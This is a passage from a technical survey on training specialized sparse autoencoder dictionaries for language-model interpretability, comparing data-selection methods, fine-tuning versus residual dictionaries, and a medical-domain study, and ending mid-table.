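The score therefore favors text that is close to the seed set in subject and on which the general dictionary fails in the same way, as we would expect of passages that contain the same missing concept. The lecture scores low even though it is good physics. The Russian page also scores too low, because few latents fire on both Russian and English text. The score rises in proportion to the size of the errors, so a few tokens with unusually large activations could largely determine a page's rank.

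The full score covers all the weights, so the decoder's offset c adds 4(e·e′), and the encoder adds terms that are zero unless the two tokens share an active latent. A page's score against the seed set is the sum over all pairs of tokens. This equals the dot product of the page's gradient and the seed set's gradient, so the seed set's gradient only has to be computed once. Even so, every candidate has to pass through the language model and the dictionary, which takes too much compute for billions of tokens. Muhamed and colleagues therefore used BM25 or dense retrieval to reduce the corpus first and applied TracIn only to what remained.

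### The physics experiment

Muhamed and colleagues started from a public dictionary with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2b, a first-generation Gemma model. The dictionary's developer had trained it on OpenWebText, the same corpus that Muhamed and colleagues then searched, so the specialized training mainly changed the proportions of text drawn from that corpus.

The seed set was 9,200 tokens of arXiv physics papers. Each method expanded it about 1,500-fold, to 13.9 million tokens. For the two TracIn variants, BM25 or dense retrieval first cut OpenWebText to 1%, and TracIn then picked the 13.9 million tokens, about 15% of that subset. The researchers trained the dictionary for 1,000 steps on each selection. As a baseline, they continued training the same dictionary on OpenWebText without selection. They repeated everything at eight sparsity penalty strengths and averaged the results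 over three training runs.

One test used 4.8 million tokens of arXiv physics text, similar in form to the seed set. The other used 700,000 tokens of physics instructions, the kind of text developers use to train a model to follow requests, which covers the same subject in a different form. A dictionary that had only learned the layout of research papers would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Both tests measured perplexity, the exponential of the patched loss, at L0 values from 60 to 140.

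On the arXiv text, the two TracIn variants did best, with about equal results, followed closely by dense retrieval alone, then BM25, then the unselected baseline. On the instructions, the dictionary trained on BM25's selection did much worse, and dense retrieval again beat it. This is probably because BM25 had matched the wording of research papers as much as their content. BM25's good results on the arXiv text would then be partly due to style.

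The researchers also trained on the seed set itself for several passes. This improved results on arXiv text but worsened them on the instructions. The seed set has only 9,200 tokens, so the dictionary can overfit to its particular sentences and layout. This is the clearest reason in the experiment to retrieve more text instead of repeating the seed.

Dense retrieval looks like the sensible default, because adding TracIn requires running the language model on the entire 1% of the corpus for a gain that Muhamed and colleagues call marginal. TracIn helped more after BM25, where it closed the gap on the arXiv text, probably by discarding pages that shared words with the seed set but weren't difficult for the dictionary in the same way.

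Two features of the design weaken these results. The researchers label the seed set as their validation data and choose the best dictionary for each sparsity penalty by validation score, so they seem to have used the same 9,200 tokens both to search for training text and to choose the dictionary. That would favor dictionaries that fit arXiv-style text. Perplexity is another average over tokens, so it can improve even if the dictionary gains no new latents for rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues examined rare tokens separately and also trained on the same physics text with the tilted loss; later sections cover both.

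They repeated the comparison on toxic text, expanding 4,072 seed tokens to 5.25 million with text from OpenWebText and training for 500 steps. Dense retrieval followed by TracIn performed best, then dense retrieval alone, BM25 with TracIn, BM25 alone, and the baseline without data selection.

### How much text is enough

Other researchers have skipped retrieval and used ready-made corpora. *domain specific saes*, an online research post, used collections of textbooks on single subjects such as high-school biology, each with 1 to 10 million tokens. *Resurrecting the Salmon* used 195,000 clinical questions with answers, about 50 million tokens. *IRDS* (2026) trained dictionaries on about 20 million tokens from 300,000 mathematics problems, taking at most 512 tokens from each. Koriagin and colleagues trained on a billion tokens each for chemistry, Russian web text and United Nations debates.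 Their figure counts tokens used in training, including any repeated text, so the corpora may be smaller.

The table compares these sizes with the number of times a concept would occur in each, at two frequencies within the domain text.

| Domain text | Tokens | Occurrences at 1 in 10,000 | Occurrences at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks on one subject | 1–10 million | 100–1,000 | 1–10 |
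| Retrieved toxic text | 5.25 million | 525 | 5 |
| Retrieved physics text | 13.9 million | 1,390 | 14 |
| Mathematics problems | 20 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| Medical questions | 50 million | 5,000 | 50 |
| Chemistry, Russian or UN debates | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Some concepts are rare even in a corpus devoted to one subject. A textbook collection of a few million tokens may contain many examples of the Meissner effect but almost none of a particular superconducting compound. The length of training also limits how many examples the dictionary sees. If the batch size of 4,096 tokens that Muhamed and colleagues report applies throughout, their 1,000 steps covered 4.1 million tokens, less than a third of the 13.9 million they had retrieved. At one occurrence per 15,000 tokens, the dictionary would have received about 270 examples of the Meissner effect.

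Nobody has established how many examples a latent needs. The closest evidence comes from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of general web text with ones trained on 500 million. The comparison covers three language models and four dictionary designs.

Reconstruction needed little data. One ReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. That dictionary is an easy case, because about 1,300 latents fired on each token, many times the usual number. But Ghosh and colleagues found that, in general, the gap in reconstruction was only modest at 5 million tokens and almost gone at 25 million. Absorption did not consistently improve with more data.

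The latents themselves settled much more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues matched each latent in a dictionary trained on less data to one in the 500-million-token dictionary, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave the same match and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
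|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token.) Even a second run on 500 million tokens would not completely match the first, so 100% is the wrong baseline for these percentages. Ghosh and colleagues note that earlier work found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. The rise with more data is still informative, because the reference dictionary is the same in every row.

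For specialized dictionaries, this suggests that a few million tokens may be enough to improve reconstruction on a domain, but that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular latent would appear again in another run. The comparison is limited because Ghosh and colleagues trained from scratch on broad text, while a dictionary that starts from general training already has latents for grammar and common vocabulary and should need less text. Their theoretical result, that a dictionary trained on a random sample converges to the one trained on everything, also assumes that the sample has the same mix of text as the full corpus, and domain retrieval deliberately changes that mix. Nobody appears to have tested the question directly by training specialized dictionaries on growing amounts of text from one domain and counting the known concepts that gain a latent.

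Training compute is rarely the obstacle at this scale. *IRDS* reports that training a dictionary on a machine with eight GPUs took 18 minutes for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 72 minutes for one with 8 billion. Muhamed and colleagues' runs took under 12 hours on four GPUs.

### Weak seed sets and uniform text

All the retrieval methods depend on the seed set, which Muhamed and colleagues list as a limitation. An unrepresentative seed set can lead the search away from relevant concepts or pass its biases on to the dictionary. The researchers did not test how much the results change with a different seed set.

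A small random sample will also miss most rare concepts. If the Meissner effect occurs on one token in ten thousand of physics text, a seed set of 9,200 tokens has about a 40% chance of not mentioning it. Dense retrieval can partly compensate by finding pages on related subjects, but a researcher who knows which concepts matter should include them deliberately, for example by taking a few sentences on each entry in a textbook's glossary. The size of the seed set seems less important. In an experiment on professional biographies, Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 8 million tokens using five examples and trained a useful dictionary on them.

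The form of the text is a separate problem. Layout, punctuation and stock phrases are among the most frequent things in any corpus, so by the frequency argument a dictionary learns latents for them before it learns latents for the subject matter. Muhamed and colleagues published automatically written explanations of the first few active latents in their physics dictionary. Most describe form, such as the digit 0 in citations, commas between clauses and abbreviated journal names. Several mention physics, but only to describe the kind of writing in which the symbols or words appear, and none names a particular physical concept. The general dictionary they started from has similar latents, so retrieval did not create them, but training on a corpus made up entirely of papers provides no incentive to replace them.

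Corpora of questions and answers are even more uniform. The 195,000 clinical examples share a format, so a dictionary trained only on them may represent a medical concept the way it appears in exam questions. Researchers can reduce this risk by training on a mix of textbooks, articles and discussions of the same subject. They can detect the problem by testing the dictionary on text about the same subject in another form, as Muhamed and colleagues did.

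Some domains have too little text, but the search will still return 13.9 million tokens if the researcher asks for that many, even if the corpus has fewer relevant ones. Reading a sample of pages near the cut-off shows whether the search has run out of relevant text. To measure how much more common the concept is in the retrieved text, the researcher can run the linear probe from the previous section on samples of retrieved and general text, correct for its false alarms, and compare how often it detects the concept. If the concept is only ten times as frequent in the retrieved text, a smaller M or a better seed set may help more than additional training. When relevant text is scarce, the researcher can search a larger corpus, train on the same text repeatedly and accept the resulting overfitting, or write synthetic text, which tends to be uniform. New latents that fire on only a few tokens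 may also stay undertrained, a problem discussed in the section on keeping general coverage. If a concept is almost absent from every public corpus, the language model may not represent it at all.

### Selecting text with the dictionary's own latents

A dictionary can also serve as the search tool. Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FineScope*, used one to select training data for language models that they had made smaller by removing parts. They trained dictionaries on RedPajama, a broad public corpus, and represented each text by its latent activations. A candidate's score was its highest cosine with any seed example:

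s(candidate) = max over seeds of cos(f_candidate, f_seed).

Scoring a text by its maximum similarity to the seeds, rather than its average, suits a domain with several subtopics because the text only has to resemble one seed. GPT-4 wrote ten seed questions for each of three subject areas, and the researchers used them to select between 2,100 and 2,401 examples per area.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on the selected examples and, for comparison, on examples chosen with an ordinary sentence-embedding model. Selection by latents gave higher accuracy in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points. Raising the number of seed examples from 5 to 25 made little difference. Their content may matter more, judging by the published seeds. The ten for science and engineering include two about mitochondria and none about chemistry. The humanities list repeats at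 least two questions from the social science list, one of them about reducing inflation.

These results concern language models, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to training a dictionary. If the general dictionary has no latent for the Meissner effect, its activations on a Meissner passage look like those on any other passage about superconductors and magnetism. Selection by latents therefore finds text that resembles the seed set in the concepts the dictionary already captures, but it cannot select for the missing one. The TracIn score multiplies this similarity, f·f′, by e·e′, which compares the errors, where the missing concept remains. A researcher who wants to fill gaps in a dictionary should keep the error term, or rank pages with a tool that does not depend on the dictionary, such as Contriever.

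Another way to look for rare concepts is to select activations for variety. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. In Gemma 2 2B, farthest-point sampling mainly collected activations with large norms. At 5 million tokens, their average norm was 28.8% higher than in the full stream. Dictionaries trained on them reconstructed activations less well than those trained on random samples, but their latents got better automatic explanations in 79% of comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether these dictionaries had more latents for rare concepts.

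Variety could be more useful after retrieval, because TracIn scores each page independently and may fill the corpus with near-copies of one good match. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) addresses the same problem in data for training language models. It represents each example by a gradient over a dictionary's latents, goes through the examples from the largest gradient to the smallest, and keeps an example only if its gradient's cosine similarity to that of every example already kept is below a threshold. Applied to retrieved physics pages, this rule would drop a page that corrects the same error in the same way as one already kept, leaving room for a page on a different error. But a strict threshold would also remove the repeated examples of a rare concept that a new latent needs in order to form.

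## Choosing a starting point: fine-tuning, a new small dictionary, or the leftover error

The researcher in the example has a corpus of physics text and a general dictionary with no latent for the Meissner effect. They can fine-tune the general dictionary on the text, train a new small dictionary on it, or train a small residual dictionary on the part of each activation that the general dictionary fails to reconstruct. All three improve reconstruction on the domain, but they differ in whether they produce latents for concepts that the general dictionary lacks.

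### How the three approaches work

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the general dictionary and continues its training on domain text. The target is still the whole activation x, and the number of latents stays the same. Muhamed and colleagues chose this approach for their physics dictionary.

A dictionary trained from scratch starts from random weights and also has to reconstruct x. It can be much smaller than the general dictionary because it only has to work on one subject. But x also includes grammar and common vocabulary, so the dictionary must use some of its latents to relearn them.

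A residual dictionary also starts small and random, but it works alongside the general dictionary, whose weights the researcher freezes. If x̂ is the general dictionary's reconstruction and ê is the output of the residual dictionary, the training loss is

Loss = mean over tokens of ( ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖² + λ Σ zᵢ ),

where the penalty covers only the new latents. The final reconstruction is x̂ + ê, and its L0 is the sum of the two dictionaries' L0 values. The general dictionary already handles most of the grammar, which should leave the new latents free for what it misses.

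Jacob Drori compared the three approaches in 2024 on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, whose activations have 2,048 entries. The table lists the sizes in that experiment.

| | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | General dictionary | Random | Random |
| Training target | x | x | x − x̂ |
| Latents trained | 32,768 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Latents in use afterwards | 32,768 | 4,096 | 36,864 |

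The three starting points take nearly the same compute, because most of it goes into running the language model to obtain the activations. The largest dictionary in the table has about 134 million weights and the small ones about 17 million, while the layers of Gemma 2B up to layer 12 have more than a billion. A researcher can also store the activations and train several dictionaries on them. Each activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so at two bytes per entry, the activations for 13.9 million tokens take up about 64 gigabytes.

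### Drori's comparison

Drori trained gated dictionaries, which determine separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, on the textbook collections mentioned earlier. Those collections also covered physics, college mathematics and economics. Drori calls the residual dictionary a specialized SAE, or SSAE, but Muhamed and colleagues use that acronym for a fine-tuned general dictionary.

The first measurement was patched loss on the textbooks, at a range of L0 values. The fine-tuned dictionary and the one trained from scratch tended to do slightly better than the residual dictionary. Drori's formula for the share of loss recovered is

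(L − L_clean) / (L_general − L_clean),

where L_general is the patched loss with the general dictionary and L is the loss with the specialized one. As printed, this gives the share of the gap that remains. If L_clean is 2.0, L_general is 2.4 and L is 2.1, the formula gives 0.25, although the specialized dictionary has closed 75% of the gap. A reader who takes the formula literally would rank the methods in reverse.

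Drori then counted how often each latent fires on OpenWebText. The frequency histograms for the fine-tuned and general dictionaries looked the same. Typical latents in the residual dictionary fired much less often than those in either alternative. Latents for tail concepts should be rare on web text, but latents that respond to noise can also be rare, so frequency alone doesn't show that the new latents are useful.

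The third measurement was similarity to existing latents. For each latent in a specialized dictionary, Drori found the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the general dictionary:

similarity(j) = max over i of cos(dⱼ, dᵢ).

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an online post, explains why researchers usually compare latents by their decoder directions. The decoder direction determines what a latent contributes to the reconstruction, whereas the encoder direction reflects the need to avoid interference from other concepts as well as to detect the latent's own. Drori also compared the encoders, because they determine which texts make a latent fire. Fine-tuned latents were very similar to existing ones, and their encoders had barely changed. The texts that activated them most strongly were therefore the same as before, so a person would write the same explanations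 from them. Drori shows the histograms for high-school physics and reports that the other subjects looked the same.

The residual dictionary's latents were the least similar to existing ones. This is partly because it was trained to reconstruct the general dictionary's leftover error, and the general dictionary had already removed much of what lies along its own directions. Low similarity shows that the latents are different, but not that they correspond to concepts.

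Drori and a colleague, Wilson Wu, therefore rated the latents by hand. They drew 100 at random from the dictionary trained from scratch on college mathematics and 100 from the residual dictionary. For each latent, they wrote one explanation based on the web passages that activated it most strongly and another based on the mathematics passages that did so. They scored each explanation 0 if it was unrelated to mathematics (verbs at the end of a sentence), 1 if it was loosely related (the word "dimension") and 2 if it was strongly related (base cases in proofs by induction). Neither rater knew which dictionary a latent came from. Residual latents scored higher on average, and biology textbooks gave similar results.

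The raters also marked 22 of the 200 residual latents as particularly "nice", compared with 7 of the 200 from dictionaries trained from scratch. If the true shares were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The "nice" residual latents included ones for the associative law, expressions rewritten in factorized form, and natural selection changing the frequency of genes. The associativity latent did not fire on the web text. The dictionaries trained from scratch also had some good latents, including one for circles and one for energy loss and the second law of thermodynamics. The raters did not score the fine-tuned latents because the texts that activated them matched those that activated the general dictionary's latents.

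Drori calls these conclusions tentative because they rest on one model and a few datasets. The raters were also investigators, and the "nice" label reflected personal taste. Hiding the source of each latent protects against favoritism, but the two raters may still share a view of what makes a latent good. The widths were also slightly unequal, giving the residual approach 12.5% more latents in total than the fine-tuned dictionary. That may have helped its patched loss a little, but the loss was still slightly worse than the fine-tuned dictionary's.

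### Better reconstruction without new latents

Fine-tuning can lower the loss by adjusting latents that already exist. Suppose the general dictionary has a latent for magnetism with decoder direction d, which always fires with strength 1. In physics text, the Meissner effect is present on a share q of the tokens where this latent fires. It adds a perpendicular direction m with strength 1, for which the dictionary has no latent. The missing concept then causes an average error of q on these tokens. If fine-tuning changes the decoder direction to d + cm, the average error becomes

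q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c².

This is smallest at c = q, where it equals q(1 − q). With q = 0.3, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.21. The new direction has a cosine of 0.96 with the old one, and the latent fires on the same tokens as before. It is still a magnetism latent, but it now adds a little of the Meissner direction every time it fires. Thousands of small changes like this could greatly improve reconstruction. On general text, where magnetism usually appears without the Meissner effect, the same change adds error, which is one source of forgetting.

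A separate Meissner latent would reduce the error more. Using the reduction of 0.81 per occurrence calculated in the first section, it would reduce the error by 0.24 per firing of the magnetism latent, compared with 0.09 for the adjusted direction. Fine-tuning may not reach this solution because the gradient for a latent's decoder weights is proportional to how strongly the latent fires. A latent that never fires on physics text gets no gradient there and cannot become a Meissner latent. Latents that do fire already represent something else, and moving one of them to the new concept would at first increase the error. A dictionary with random weights avoids this problem because its latents don't yet represent other concepts. Drori did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that fine-tuned encoders barely change.

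A small dictionary trained from scratch is prone to the same kind of blending. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this hedging and finds that it is worse in narrower dictionaries. Hedging may be one reason Drori's raters found the latents trained from scratch less specific than the residual ones, though having to relearn grammar could also explain the difference.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, showed that reconstruction can improve while every latent fires on exactly the same tokens as before. They used dictionaries of 2,048 latents for Pythia-70m, a very small open model. The L1 penalty had made firing strengths too small, so they removed it, froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor and retrained the decoder. Reconstruction error fell by 9%, and the increase in perplexity caused by the dictionary fell by 24%. The retrained decoder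 directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. Adjusting only the scaling factors and the decoder's offset reduced the error by 6% and the perplexity increase by 16%. When they let the encoder train as well, many more latents fired per token, because the loss no longer penalized firing.

The reverse can also happen, with latents changing while the reconstruction stays the same. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear dictionary whose decoder D has perpendicular columns of length one and whose encoder is Dᵀ. Multiplying D by any rotation Q leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

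(DQ)(DQ)ᵀx = DQQᵀDᵀx = DDᵀx.

A rotation of 45 degrees turns two latents z₁ and z₂ into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. A concept that one latent represented before now affects both with equal strength. A probe that reads both latents loses no information, but a researcher looking for a single latent for the concept won't find one. A sparsity penalty discourages this, because the rotation raises the penalty on a concept of strength 1 from λ to 1.41λ. The proof shows only that reconstruction quality can't rule out such a rotation, not that fine-tuning causes one.

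The physics dictionary of Muhamed and colleagues shows how this matters in practice. It beat the unselected baseline on perplexity, but when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations of its latents and then used them to predict which texts would activate each latent, the predictions were no better than for the baseline. The researchers also compared how often each latent fired in the two dictionaries:

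log₂ ( (M + 1) / (B + 1) ),

where M is the latent's activation count in the fine-tuned dictionary and B its count in the baseline. The most common value was about 0, meaning no change, although more latents had gained activations than lost them. In their experiment on biographies, 908 latents fired above a strength of 0.01 after fine-tuning, compared with 602 before. Some of the additional latents may represent something new, while others may be old latents that now fire a little more strongly.

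Patched loss is therefore the wrong basis for choosing a method when someone wants a latent for a named concept. In the Meissner example, fine-tuning might raise explained variance on physics text from 0.66 to 0.72 but leave the best latent's F1 at 0.38. The researcher would notice that F1 had not improved only by searching for the concept again on the labelled passages.

### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

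A researcher who does want a lower patched loss can train for it directly. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final phase to ordinary dictionary training, covering the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this phase is

½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the language model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. The factor α is recalculated for every batch to keep the two terms equally large. On Gemma 2 2B and a smaller Pythia model, this method closed 20–50% of the gap between the patched loss and the unmodified model's loss.

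The phase takes more compute per token, because the language model has to run twice and then pass gradients back through its later layers. Karvonen estimates that this takes about four times the compute of a single run. The researcher also cannot use stored activations for it, but 25 million tokens is a small part of the total used in most training.

Much of the gain from fine-tuning seems to come from correcting a simple error. Karvonen changed the dictionary's weights only by matrices of rank 2, so that all latents could move only along the same two directions, and still captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adjusted the language model instead of the dictionary and closed 30–55% of the gap. Combining these methods improves little on using one alone, which suggests that they all correct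 the same error.

In Karvonen's tests, single latents in ReLU dictionaries matched known concepts better after the final phase, but the dictionaries were worse at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier. TopK dictionaries changed less, and their changes were less consistent. In three of the four dictionaries whose weights Karvonen tracked, the decoder changed more than the encoder, as in Drori's fine-tuned dictionaries. All of this training used general text, so the gain could differ on physics text. A researcher who plans to run the language model with the reconstruction in place can reasonably add such a phase, but it is unlikely to produce a latent for the Meissner effect.

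### Later evidence

Koriagin and colleagues came closest to replicating Drori's comparison. They compared full fine-tuning with a residual dictionary of 1,024 latents on Qwen-2.5-7B, training on a billion tokens per domain, at least a hundred times as much as Drori's textbooks provided. Fine-tuning again gave the best reconstruction on the domain, but it also caused severe forgetting.

They also tested where the gain from fine-tuning comes from by taking the 1,024 latents that fine-tuning had changed most and adding them to the original general dictionary. The table gives explained variance on each domain.

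| Text | General dictionary | After full fine-tuning | General dictionary plus the 1,024 most changed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.703 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.590 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.505 |

The added latents account for only 6–13% of the gain, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to many latents. However, the test may understate their contribution because a changed latent sits beside its original, and when both fire, the reconstruction can include the same component twice.

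Residual dictionaries reached 0.774, 0.716 and 0.725 on the three domains and, as in Drori's experiment, scored lower than full fine-tuning. On the United Nations debates, their latents were also less similar to existing ones than the latents added in the table's last column. Koriagin and colleagues did not train a small dictionary from scratch or have people rate latents blind, so Drori's finding that residual latents are more specific to the subject than latents from scratch still depends on two raters' judgments.

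Fine-tuning suits work on a single domain that needs accurate reconstructions, such as tracing how a model computes its answers. A residual dictionary is the better first choice for finding missing concepts, if the error contains linear structure that new latents can capture. Training from scratch makes sense when no good general dictionary exists for the layer, or when the researcher wants one compact dictionary for the whole subject, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* did for medicine. The researcher in the example can reuse the same activations to train both a residual dictionary and one from scratch, then compare their best latents for the Meissner effect on the thousand labelled passages.

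## Training only on domain text: the case of medicine

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, Charles O'Neill, Mudith Jayasekara and Max Kirkby, of the London company Parsed, argue for leaving broad text out of training altogether. They trained dictionaries only on medical questions and report much better reconstruction than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. They conclude that single-domain dictionaries are the most promising direction for this kind of interpretability research.

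Medical dictionaries already existed. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) describes some with 6,144 latents, trained on 38,427 clinical notes. But its language model was a small medical one, and its published test losses compare two training methods rather than medical and general text. O'Neill and colleagues studied general-purpose models, for which a general dictionary can serve as a baseline.

### The corpus and the dictionaries

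The corpus combines six public question sets, totaling about 195,000 examples and 50 million tokens. MedMCQA supplies 183,000 examples from medical entrance exams, or 94% of the total. Another 10,200 come from professional licensing exams, and the remaining 1,160 come from three medical parts of a general knowledge benchmark and a set of questions about research abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues formatted every example the same way, as a single string containing the question, answer options, correct answer and any explanation. They reasoned that the dictionary would then need fewer latents for the layout. This is plausible, but the earlier concern about training only on exam questions remains.

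The researchers trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For the smaller model they used 16,384 and 65,536 latents and a target L0 of 20. For the larger one they used every power of two from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents and raised the target L0 with the width, from 20 to about 650. The training loss penalizes the squared difference between L0 and its target, so they could choose the sparsity directly.

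Every dictionary was trained on 49 million tokens, roughly one pass over the corpus. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used 4 to 16 billion tokens for its general dictionaries.

| Latents | Medical tokens per latent | Gemma Scope training tokens | Gemma Scope tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3,000 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| 65,536 | 750 | 8 billion | 122,000 |
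| 1,048,576 | 47 | 16 billion | 15,000 |

Each latent gets more training examples than the number of tokens per latent suggests, because many latents fire on each token. At an L0 of 650, the average latent in the widest medical dictionary would fire about 30,000 times during training (47 tokens per latent × 650). But common latents account for most of those firings, and a concept that occurs once per million tokens appears only 49 times in the whole run. The widest dictionary also has five times as many latents as the corpus has questions, so some latents may respond to the wording of individual questions. O'Neill and colleagues do not report how many latents ever fire.

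### Better reconstruction than Gemma Scope

O'Neill and colleagues found that the medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every L0 they compared, and also scored higher on loss recovered. They publish these results as curves and do not specify whether the 15–20% is relative or in percentage points. If Gemma Scope explained 0.70 of the variance, an 18% gain would bring the medical dictionaries to 0.83 if it is relative and 0.88 if it is in percentage points.

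They did rule out one simple cause. A dictionary can score badly just because its reconstructions are too small, in which case multiplying them all by a constant would improve them. The test is the ratio

γ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂·x),

which equals 1 when no such rescaling would help. It was close to 1 for both sets of dictionaries. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. A reconstruction that captures 80% of an activation's squared length, and whose error is perpendicular to it, has √0.8 = 0.89 of the activation's length and still gives γ = 1.

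### A narrower domain or a familiar test

By the frequency argument, a dictionary learns whatever is common in its training text, so it has an advantage on tests that resemble that text. The medical dictionaries had this advantage over Gemma Scope, which was trained on a broad mix of text like the one Google used to pretrain the first Gemma models. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of training on a narrow domain from the benefit of being tested on similar text. A general dictionary would presumably beat a medical one on web pages, but that wouldn't be an argument against medical dictionaries.

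The type of text alone can shift the scores. Lieberum and colleagues ran their Gemma Scope dictionaries on eight collections, including Wikipedia, legal opinions and scientific papers, and measured how much each reconstruction increased the language model's loss. The increase was smallest on a set of mathematics exercises, possibly because they are formulaic. It was largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and they attribute this to mostly English training text. Exam questions in a uniform format are also formulaic, so a dictionary trained on them may get much of its score from the format. None of the eight collections is medical, so these tests do not measure how well Gemma Scope handles medical text in general.

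The dictionaries also differ in training procedure and in the amount of text. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares its own dictionaries with Gemma Scope, warns that Gemma Scope's exact training text is undocumented and that it saw at least ten times as many tokens. In the medical comparison, Gemma Scope saw 80 to 330 times as many. More training should help Gemma Scope, which makes the medical result more impressive, unless the medical dictionaries were tested on questions they had already seen. O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out test set. With 3,000 tokens per latent, the smallest dictionary probably did not memorize enough to produce such a large gap, but the widest one might have benefited from memorization.

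A fairer experiment would train a second dictionary on 49 million tokens of broad text with the same code, then test both dictionaries on unseen exam questions, clinical notes and web pages. If the medical dictionary also did better on the clinical notes, its advantage would come from the subject rather than the exam format.

Even that would not justify dropping broad text, because O'Neill and colleagues did not try adapting a general dictionary, either by fine-tuning Gemma Scope on the medical corpus or by training a residual dictionary on its errors. Both methods raised explained variance by at least a quarter of its original value in Koriagin and colleagues' chemistry experiment, though that experiment used a different model.

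### What the latents respond to

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the latents are easier to interpret. As in the test of the physics dictionary, a language model explained each latent and then used the explanation to predict which new passages activate it. GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation after reading 40 passages, some with strong and some with weak activations. The detection score is the F1 score of the predictions.

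The researchers say the medical dictionary scored higher than Gemma Scope, but they show the scores only as a plot. Its caption lists widths of 65,000 and 32,000 latents, so the two dictionaries may have differed in size. The published examples give a better idea of how the dictionaries differ. The table shows six from each, not paired with one another.

| Medical dictionary | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
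|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Forms of the word "get" | 0.99 |
| The femur in orthopedic injuries | 1.00 | Forms of the word "used" | 0.99 |
| "Lapse", as in "prolapse" | 0.97 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | Means, averages and ages | 0.97 |
| Atria and ventricles of the heart | 0.93 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells of the inner ear | 0.91 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

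Both dictionaries' published examples, ten medical and nine from Gemma Scope, average an F1 score of 0.95. A latent for the word "often" is as easy to explain as one for mononucleosis, so a high detection score is not evidence that a latent represents a medical concept. The examples do suggest that the medical dictionary has more latents for medical subjects, consistent with the frequency argument. However, O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how they chose the examples, and nobody searched Gemma Scope for a mononucleosis latent. The medical dictionary also has latents for linguistic form, including one for conjunctions that introduce exceptions. The "lapse" latent fires on both uterine prolapse and prolapse of a heart valve, so it may represent part of a word instead of a condition.

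Two features of the test limit its relevance to rare concepts. It included only latents with at least 250 activating examples. The corpus contains about 191,000 passages of the length used, so a latent had to fire in at least one passage in about 770. A latent for a disease that appears in 100 questions would not have qualified, though such latents are the main reason to train a specialized dictionary. The non-activating passages were also chosen at random, so an explanation only had to name the subject to distinguish mononucleosis from other exam questions. Distinguishing it from infections with similar symptoms would be a harder test.

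The researchers matched each Gemma Scope latent to its nearest counterpart in the medical dictionary, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Most latents with a close match on one measure also had a close match on the other. The researchers did not count how many medical latents lack a counterpart in Gemma Scope, which would be a better measure of what domain training added.

Some of the paper's claims have no published results behind them. The abstract mentions human evaluations. The discussion mentions steering experiments, in which a researcher strengthens or suppresses a latent and observes the model's output, and says they showed that medical latents give more precise control over the model. Neither the results section nor the appendices include human ratings or steering results.

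### The remaining error

O'Neill and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that the medical dictionaries learned most of the linear structure in the domain and left a smaller, mostly nonlinear error. For dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the linear map described earlier, which predicts the reconstruction error from the activation. The map predicted less of the error for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope (a lower R²), and the nonlinear error was higher. The size of the error on each token was also harder to predict. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that a dictionary of reasonable size could learn every concept a domain requires.

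The lower R² fits that account. The higher nonlinear error does not, because Engels and colleagues define it as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. The two are related approximately by

Nonlinear error ≈ (1 − explained variance) × (1 − R²).

The following numbers are invented. Each medical row assumes a relative gain in explained variance of about 17%.

| | Explained variance | R² of the error | Nonlinear error |
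|---|---|---|---|
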